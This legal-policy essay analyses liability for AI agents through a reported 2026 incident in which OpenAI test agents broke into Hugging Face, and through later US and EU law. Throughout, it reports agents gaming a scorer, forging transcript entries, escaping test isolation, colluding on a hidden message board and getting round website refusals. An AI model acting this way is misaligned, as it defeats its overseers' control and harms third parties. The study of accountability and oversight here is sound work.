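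OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut off their access. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered them.

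Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It had to run an open model on its own computers instead. Filters that cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker can hinder attribution, although Hugging Face says the analysis still took hours instead of the usual days.

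OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August.

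Chocron and colleagues describe a missing link between behaviour and operator, and this case fits their account well. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the behaviour, OpenAI, the operator, had a record of its own agents, and the two companies had to compare them. They could do so because OpenAI asked, whereas a hostile operator that found stolen credentials on its own systems would have kept quiet.

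Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI could have found out sooner. Agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline and repaired it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

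A claimant could use these dates to argue negligence or even recklessness, since OpenAI restarted the tests two days after learning that its agents had seized control of one of its systems. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the weakness it knew about and that the agents then found a different one. In its report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

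### What the transcripts showed

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on two main sources. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

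The transcripts showed that the task's instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, though they had not meant to set impossible tasks. Agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat.

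Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But in their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

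Wijk and colleagues also found from the chains of thought that understanding the scorer was a stronger motive for the agents than stealing answers, partly because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate answer. This corrected a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. The motive could not have been established from Hugging Face's own log, which recorded what the agents did on its servers.

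Many agents described the attack as outside their task, or as unethical, and joined anyway. Of 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. In their reasoning, they cited the value of the research to other agents and a general wish to help them. A reader commented on the LessWrong forum's copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, about an agent that refused to participate because it judged the activity malicious.

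If a human burglar had written such notes, a prosecutor would use them to prove knowledge. The agents' notes prove much less, because a court would ask what OpenAI and its employees knew. The notes are the most detailed evidence of a state of mind, but it is that of the agents, the only participants the court cannot punish.

The messages also showed how the agents divided the work. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a suffix that OpenAI redacted, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. The recipients often passed on parts of the work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had done work that originated with PHASEONE. The investigators could reconstruct delegation chains without signed records of the kind Mandato proposes. For the attack on Hugging Face, though, the chains led back to other agents and not to a person who had ordered it.

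### Forged entries and missing records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, the agents had faked actions, so that the record showed one command while another ran. Their stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler cases.

A hash chain would not have solved this problem, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. A recorder outside the agents' control, like Mandato's proxy, would have been better protection.

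Tamper-evident logging could also have shown whether agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator control over the system that held the board by 19 July, so they could have deleted or edited messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues think tampering unlikely, since the agents had little reason to do it. Investigators could have checked for such changes if OpenAI had sent a Merkle root of the board to an outside timestamping authority every hour.

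The transcripts covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They gave no exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Nobody could explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

There were more than a thousand transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free. This was an uncomfortable choice because about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

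The analysis agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents, so a defence lawyer could challenge evidence prepared this way.

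### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of the company's own investigation.

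OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, and it allowed the published report to quote only thirty passages from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

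In OpenAI's favour, it gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them return twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Outsiders had much less access to the evidence against GTG-1002. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits, and they say the report discloses anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

Even so, a court deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent would need answers to the excluded questions, such as what staff made of the alert on 27 June, who decided to resume testing on 7 July, and what they had read. OpenAI's own report is the main public source on these points. It is fairly candid, but it comes from the company that might have to pay damages. Anyone who sued could demand the underlying documents.

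METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and inspect their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The LessWrong commenter went further, suggesting that the law should compel companies to admit investigators after incidents above a certain severity, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

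### How long victims waited

Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, but it didn't learn who was responsible until OpenAI told it. Other victims waited longer to find out. In the table, "notice" is the date when a developer told the victim that the developer's agents were involved, and a dash means the date is unclear.

| Incident | Harm | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
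|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | 24 September |
| RubyGems (suspected OpenAI agents) | May 2026 | OpenAI has said it is investigating | – | – |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | – | – | 30 July |

The delay between harm and notice was nine days for Hugging Face and 84 for Australia. In the Australian case, OpenAI had told an agent to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a government statistics site refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the refusals. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

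OpenAI noticed this in August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the company said it had spent the time before notifying Australia "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that officials checked the mailbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. The message took another five days to reach the country's cyber security centre. Emails and text messages revealed more delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

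RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, had to stop accepting new users in May after an attack that involved hundreds of packages. Outside researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a November review by the law firm Dickinson Wright, the researchers pointed to package names containing "oai" and to code that looked machine-written. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because anyone can put those letters in a name and many models write code. OpenAI's own transcripts would be much more persuasive.

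The Anthropic incidents also took place during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

The table has only two complete rows, too few to establish a pattern, and it cannot include incidents that nobody has noticed. But Hugging Face had already gone public about its breach, which probably helps explain why the delay was shorter in its case. OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's findings with its own files. Australia apparently did not know that anything had happened, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to look for the problem, recognise it and report it. Evidence is also lost during long delays, as with the phone records that were gone when the Palisades investigators began.

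### Who was the specification author?

ExploitGym's developers wrote the tasks. OpenAI built the models, configured the test, switched off the safeguards and launched the agents. Both therefore count as specification authors.

The developers contributed to the outcome by including impossible tasks, but it would be harsh to blame them for the break-in. Impossible tasks do not normally lead to break-ins, and the developers' instructions ruled out unintended approaches. OpenAI, not the developers, controlled the models, the network and the safeguards. It also knew about the earlier warnings and could not blame a supplier for the model.

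Responsibility would be harder to assign if a university had written the tasks, a testing company had run them and a laboratory had supplied the model. After the breach, the university could point to its instructions, the testing company could say it relied on the laboratory's description of the model, and the laboratory could say it never chose the test. All three could be telling the truth, and none might have known enough to foresee the attack.

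Economists of law often recommend placing liability on the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. If the laboratory knew that the model had escaped its limits in June, it could have warned the testing company at almost no cost. If it did, and the testing company ignored the warning, the testing company should be liable. Deciding this depends more on the messages between the organisations than on the text of the task.

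Contracts can shift the cost of an AI's mistakes from the provider to its customers. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which company pays in the end, but a victim like Hugging Face never agreed to it and could still sue the provider.

The agents themselves wrote the instructions closest to the attack. Once an agent reached the message board, it received requests from other agents and may have treated them as part of its task. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why an agent would do so. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the agents' messages do not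 relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

### Would a signed specification have helped?

The agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if ExploitGym's developers had signed every task, OpenAI had signed the configuration, and a public log had recorded both. Neither the tasks nor the configuration contained an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so nobody who read them beforehand would have seen a reason to stop the test.

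The signatures would not have identified OpenAI sooner either, because Hugging Face had records of an intrusion and the task did not name Hugging Face as a target.

After the attack, the signatures would mainly have helped OpenAI, by proving that its instructions were innocent. They would also have helped the public understand what went wrong. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that outsiders should see what engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents then did. With both, they could tell a human mistake from a fault in the system or the AI.

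A signature on the decision to resume testing would have been more useful than one on the task. If a named manager had needed to sign that decision and a summary of the incidents in June and early July, a court could establish what that person knew. The requirement might also have prevented the attack, because someone preparing the summary might have asked what the agents were writing to one another.

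A mandate with enforced limits would have had a better chance of preventing the breach than a signature alone. Mandato's proxy, for example, would have denied any call to Hugging Face that the mandate's author had not authorized. But the proxy would have helped only if the agents could not bypass it, as they bypassed the isolation OpenAI enforced.

OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, but they think the filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to turn them off, since testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack anything. A monitor that alerts a person without interrupting the model would not have interfered with the test. OpenAI now plans to monitor the agents' chains of thought.

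### Consequences so far

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath*, reported a wider pause in August. OpenAI took these measures voluntarily, though they were presumably expensive. By November it had notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity, according to Dickinson Wright.

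Hugging Face made demands instead of suing. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces to researchers and to commit $100 million. Unlike victims of an anonymous attacker, Hugging Face could negotiate because it knew that OpenAI was responsible and could pay.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case and points to its published report and its decision to slow development. Florida's attorney general sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over past harm. He also wants to prevent future harm by barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party.

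Hugging Face also reported the attack to the FBI, but no prosecution appears to have followed. The main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright considers intent hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act is meant to close this gap. The warnings from May to July would matter more in a negligence claim.

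In Australia, a government taskforce is reviewing the response to the Medicare breach, and the signals intelligence agency is helping with a forensic investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. If the offence requires intent, prosecutors will have to explain how a request for figures on medicine spending amounted to an instruction to break in.

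## The proposed US AI Agent Accountability Act

American prosecutors have a similar problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Congress passed it in the 1980s to punish people who deliberately break into computers, and it is hard to apply when an agent breaks in without orders. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to reckless operators and careless developers.

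### Intent under present law

A company that sues somebody under the CFAA for taking information from its computers must prove five things, which the federal appeals judge Smith (2026) lists in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information by doing so, taken it from a "protected" computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Any computer used in interstate commerce is protected, so almost every machine on the internet qualifies.

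Intent is the hardest element to prove against a task's author. Suppose the grid company's buyer asks an agent to find the cheapest power for January, and the agent enters a supplier's private price database with a password it found online. A log may prove the intrusion, but the buyer only meant to buy electricity. Even the CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage requires that the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws may be of limited use against AI agents, because they require proof of intent and lawmakers had human offenders in mind when they set that test.

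Negligence law does not require intent. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel* that a claimant must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognises. Hacking victims can struggle to show such an injury, because many US courts don't award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. A patient harmed when an agent crashes a hospital's systems has a much stronger claim than a supplier whose only harm was the exposure of its confidential prices.

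The claim also depends on foreseeability. To decide whether the buyer was careless and whether the harm was too remote for her to be liable, a court usually asks whether a reasonable buyer would have foreseen this general kind of harm. She need not have foreseen which password the agent would find.

Victims can also argue that an agent is a defective product. Dickinson Wright notes that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Blaming the software is a weak defence. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

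### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Until recently, it was also unclear who is accessing a website when an AI agent uses it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the Amazon store, and it complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an agent. Identification would have let Amazon block the assistant. In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction.

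The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. Smith took that word to mean a person or an organisation, and he called the assistant a tool. Access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. The user had therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Because the CFAA is primarily a criminal law, courts resolve any real ambiguity in the defendant's favour, even in civil cases.

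Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling in its dispute with Perplexity AI (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling supports the case for holding authors answerable, because the person who set the task legally performed the act even though a company's servers worked out the steps. But the ruling is narrow. It assesses Amazon's chances at an early stage, and it leaves open negligence claims and cases in which a developer has more control over its agent. Another limit, which the law firm Cooley points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), is that developers run a greater risk when their agents don't use the customer's computer as a relay,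 because a developer whose agent runs on its own servers may itself be the one who accesses the target.

### What the bill would change

The act would create two new kinds of liability, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face both prosecution and civil claims if they knew or "had reason to know" that their agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

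For operators, the deliberate act would be running the agent rather than breaking in. The buyer clearly ran hers knowingly, so her case would depend on recklessness. Read literally, the Act requires the agent itself to be reckless, but US law treats an agent as a tool, and a tool has no state of mind. A court could judge recklessness only by how dangerously the agent behaved, which would make operators almost strictly liable. It could even consult the agent's chain of thought, where many of OpenAI's agents had called the attack on Hugging Face unethical.

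More likely, operators would be liable only if they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Hawley described his plan this way in the *Washington Post*, writing that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Courts would probably read the Act this way too, since they resolve ambiguities in criminal law in the defendant's favour.

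The standard for developers is lower. Hawley's article proposed charges against companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The words "had reason to know" in the announced version also cover a developer that should have known this but didn't. That standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness, which is a low threshold for a crime that could lead to prison.

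Because almost any agent that writes software well can also attack it, most developers would have reason to know that theirs could. Cases would therefore depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. A court might ask whether the developer trained the model to refuse intrusions, monitored its use and cut off accounts that abused it, and whether competitors did more. Developers couldn't be sure in advance that their safeguards would be judged reasonable.

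Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison. That threat could influence an executive whose company would treat a fine as a business expense. A prosecutor would still have to prove what that executive knew. At OpenAI, the warnings before the July breach were spread among an internal team, on-call staff and incident responders. The bill also could not apply to that breach, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

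The bill would let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. A court could then order a company to stop running an agent before it did more damage. But an attorney general has to hear about the agent first, and Australia did not learn about the intrusion into its Medicare portal for 84 days. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can already sue under the CFAA, and the bill's promise of civil liability suggests they could use that right against careless developers too.

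The bill is still a proposal. According to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators "announced" it, whereas Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced it, the formal first step in Congress. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

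### Other bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act six days after Hawley and Murphy's announcement. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It focuses on compensation from developers, while the Hawley-Murphy bill also covers operators and adds criminal penalties. A victim like Hugging Face might gain more from Trahan's approach, since it would not have to wait for a prosecutor to act.

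Both approaches depend on knowing whose agent caused the harm. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards that help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Attackers would ignore the standards, but companies could treat unidentified agents on their networks with more suspicion.

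### Three authors under present law and the bill

The bill would affect some authors much more than others. In one case, a former contractor tells an agent to break into the grid company's controls and disconnect both lines. In another, the company's buyer tells her agent to get a supplier's prices by six o'clock "whatever it takes", although the agent's developer has warned customers that it sometimes uses passwords it finds online. In a third, a laboratory switches off a model's safeguards to test how well it can hack, and the agents escape the test network and break into another company.

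| Author | Present law | Under the bill | What a signed specification or log could help to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who orders a break-in | Guilty under the CFAA; victims can also sue | Still guilty; the developer may be liable too | That he gave the order |
| Buyer who sets a careless goal | Probably not liable under the CFAA; possibly negligent | Liable if she knew of a serious risk and ignored it | The goal, the missing limits and whether she saw the warning |
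| Laboratory that runs the test | CFAA liability doubtful; negligence plausible | Exposed as both operator and developer | Which safeguards were on, earlier alerts and who approved the test |

The contractor is the easiest party to convict but also the least likely to sign anything. Present law already covers him because he intended the break-in and used the agent as his tool. The bill would help the victims mainly by giving them a second defendant, the developer, which matters if the contractor has fled or has no money. Today the developer would argue that the contractor's crime, not its model, caused the blackout. That argument would be weaker under a law that requires safeguards against this kind of misuse.

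The buyer's case depends on what she knew. Suppose the developer warns that the agent breaks into somebody's system in one of every 200 such tasks, and the average damage is $100,000. The expected loss is $500 per task, and she could have avoided most of it by spending ten minutes limiting the agent to approved websites. She was negligent, at least if the court recognises the supplier's type of loss. To show recklessness as well, a prosecutor would have to prove she knew of the risk. A record that she had opened the warning would be better evidence of this than her signature on the task, but it would prove little if the warning was on page 40 of the terms of service.

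The Perplexity ruling gives the laboratory little protection, because it ran the agents itself and they reached the victim without going through a customer's computer. The laboratory's best defence under the CFAA is that none of its staff intended the break-in. The bill would largely remove that defence, and the laboratory could hardly deny knowing that its model might hack, since it was testing for that. The parties would dispute whether isolating the network was a reasonable safeguard after the laboratory had turned off the others. A log of earlier escapes would hurt the laboratory's case, though a record of an independent review of the network might help it.

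This could give developers a reason to test less. A laboratory that never measures hacking ability has fewer documents for a prosecutor to find. The phrase "had reason to know" lets a court ask what a competent developer would have tested, which reduces the advantage of ignorance but doesn't remove it. According to Roll Call, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended at the Senate hearing that Congress require embedded evaluations during development and internal use, and that agents' chains of thought be preserved. These measures would make it harder for companies to avoid learning what their models can do.

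### Can users foresee what an agent will do?

One objection to operator liability is that users cannot predict an agent's choices. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). It seems harsh to punish a buyer for one of an agent's steps if she could not have watched them all.

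But she could have limited the agent before it started. The legal test concerns the general kind of harm, and after the incidents of 2026 a company that runs many agents should expect that one might get round a login. The objection is stronger for someone who asks an agent to buy a camera. Users can infer little about the risk of one ordinary purchase from the fact that agents sometimes hack, and the developer's tests may be the only good evidence of that risk. If general news reports were enough to make every user reckless, the bill would expose to liability the ordinary shoppers the Ninth Circuit was worried about.

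Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would remove the need to decide what either party could foresee. Strict liability would suit cases where the developer has most of the information and control. However, if only the developer had to pay, the buyer would have less reason to spend those ten minutes choosing approved websites.

### Harm that the principal could not have prevented

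*How to Count AIs*, a legal paper that proposes registered legal entities for agents, argues that holding a principal liable for harm she could not have prevented has no deterrent effect. This is correct about precautions, because the threat of damages will not make a principal more careful if nothing she could do would make the agent safer.

Strict liability may still persuade a company not to use an agent when no precaution would reduce the risk. Suppose an agent saves the company $100 per task but has a one-in-10,000 chance each time of causing $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $200 per task. Under a negligence rule, the company would not be liable if it used the agent with due care, so it would keep the $100 and victims would bear the loss. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of $100 per task and would be better off not using the agent. Strict liability has this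 effect only if the company roughly knows the risk and has enough money to pay for the damage.

A registered entity could work somewhat like a small company. It could hold the money an agent earns, and a victim could sue it without proving that a human had been careless. Registration could also have helped Hugging Face, which knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were. But agents that escape from a test may not carry any registration, and an entity with $5,000 in its account cannot pay for the damage from a blackout. The entity's losses would influence the agent only if the agent acted to protect the money. Otherwise, deterrence would depend on owners who could lose their investment, and they might control the agent no better than the buyer did.

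### Contracts that shift responsibility to customers

Some vendors' terms already make business customers solely responsible for an AI's mistakes. The bill could limit the effect of these terms, because a contract cannot transfer criminal guilt or prevent an attorney general from suing. But customers might still have to reimburse a developer for the damages it pays, unless a court refuses to enforce the terms.

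Suppose monitoring would cost a developer $1 million and prevent $5 million in damages. A developer that expects to pay those damages will buy the monitoring. If its contracts spread the damages among 500 customers, each faces an average loss of $10,000, and none can install monitoring on the developer's servers. Most customers would struggle to judge the risk, and small businesses usually have to accept standard terms, so customers are unlikely to negotiate a price low enough to make monitoring worthwhile for the developer.

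Customers should arguably be responsible for what they control, such as the passwords they give an agent. Congress could preserve that responsibility by making reimbursement clauses unenforceable only where the developer's own lack of safeguards caused the harm.

### Innovation and competition with China

Many Republicans oppose the bill's approach because they think regulation would slow American developers. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules for this reason, according to MeriTalk. At the hearing, Senator Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. The White House prefers commitments that AI executives signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reports.

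Hawley argues that other manufacturers already pay when their faulty products hurt people, and predicts that AI companies would take more care with training if they had to do the same. His bill covers only hacking, so developers of systems that summarise documents or recommend films should face little cost. Ohm's testimony that existing consumer protection and negligence law is flexible enough to deal with many AI cases could support either side, because it makes a new statute seem both less radical and less necessary.

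The burden could be heaviest for developers that publish their models' weights. The safeguards on such models are easy to remove, and several people may have modified a model before it causes harm. If courts decided that removable safeguards were never reasonable, American developers might stop publishing their most capable models, while foreign models stayed available to download. Accepting removable safeguards as reasonable would let American developers keep publishing, but the contractor could still remove the safeguards from one of their models and run it on his own computer.

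## European Union rules on logs and product liability

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep records, and its new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when software injures somebody. Neither law mentions task specification authors, so a victim who wants to hold an author responsible must show that the author has some other legal role.

### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or protect critical infrastructure. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, an organisation that uses it. If the grid company from the earlier example buys its controller from a software company, the software company is the provider and the grid company is the deployer.

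*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. Article 19, as passed in 2024, requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer.

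None of these provisions requires a tamper-evident log, so the grid company could use an ordinary text file. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave, but this does not cover a company that edits its own log. A much weaker log than Mandato's might therefore satisfy Article 12.

The log doesn't have to identify who wrote the task either. Article 12 requires logs to identify people only for systems that recognise people remotely, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must record who verified the results, but they don't have to record who ordered the search.

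*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor delegation. Article 12's wording gives this argument some support, since the log must help to identify risks and a specification without a line limit is a risk. But a provider could reply that a copy of the specification is enough to identify that risk, even without its author's name.

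### The 2026 postponement

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

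Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify a grace period for existing systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private grid company that installed a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without any duty under the AI Act to keep logs.

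The controller might also fall outside the high-risk category. AI in electricity supply is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The new definition, shown in a marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law), a system meant only to optimise performance has no safety function. A provider could therefore market the grid controller as a tool for cutting costs. A regulator could answer that its failure would black out a town, and would probably have the better argument. The provider would still have an incentive to choose its marketing carefully.

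### Strict liability for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that enter the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the old rules, so the two sets of rules will coexist for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An older AI system can come under the new rules if an update or its continuous learning changes it substantially.

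Software is now explicitly a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only damage, a defect and a causal link between them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can reasonably expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including ordinary lapses of concentration. A warning in the manual does not make an unsafe product safe. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, and member states cannot cap that liability.

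Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover losses from death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for professional purposes, and the destruction of private data. Purely financial loss doesn't qualify. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell AI agents will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its breach.

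The directive also helps claimants who cannot examine how the product works. Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form she can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

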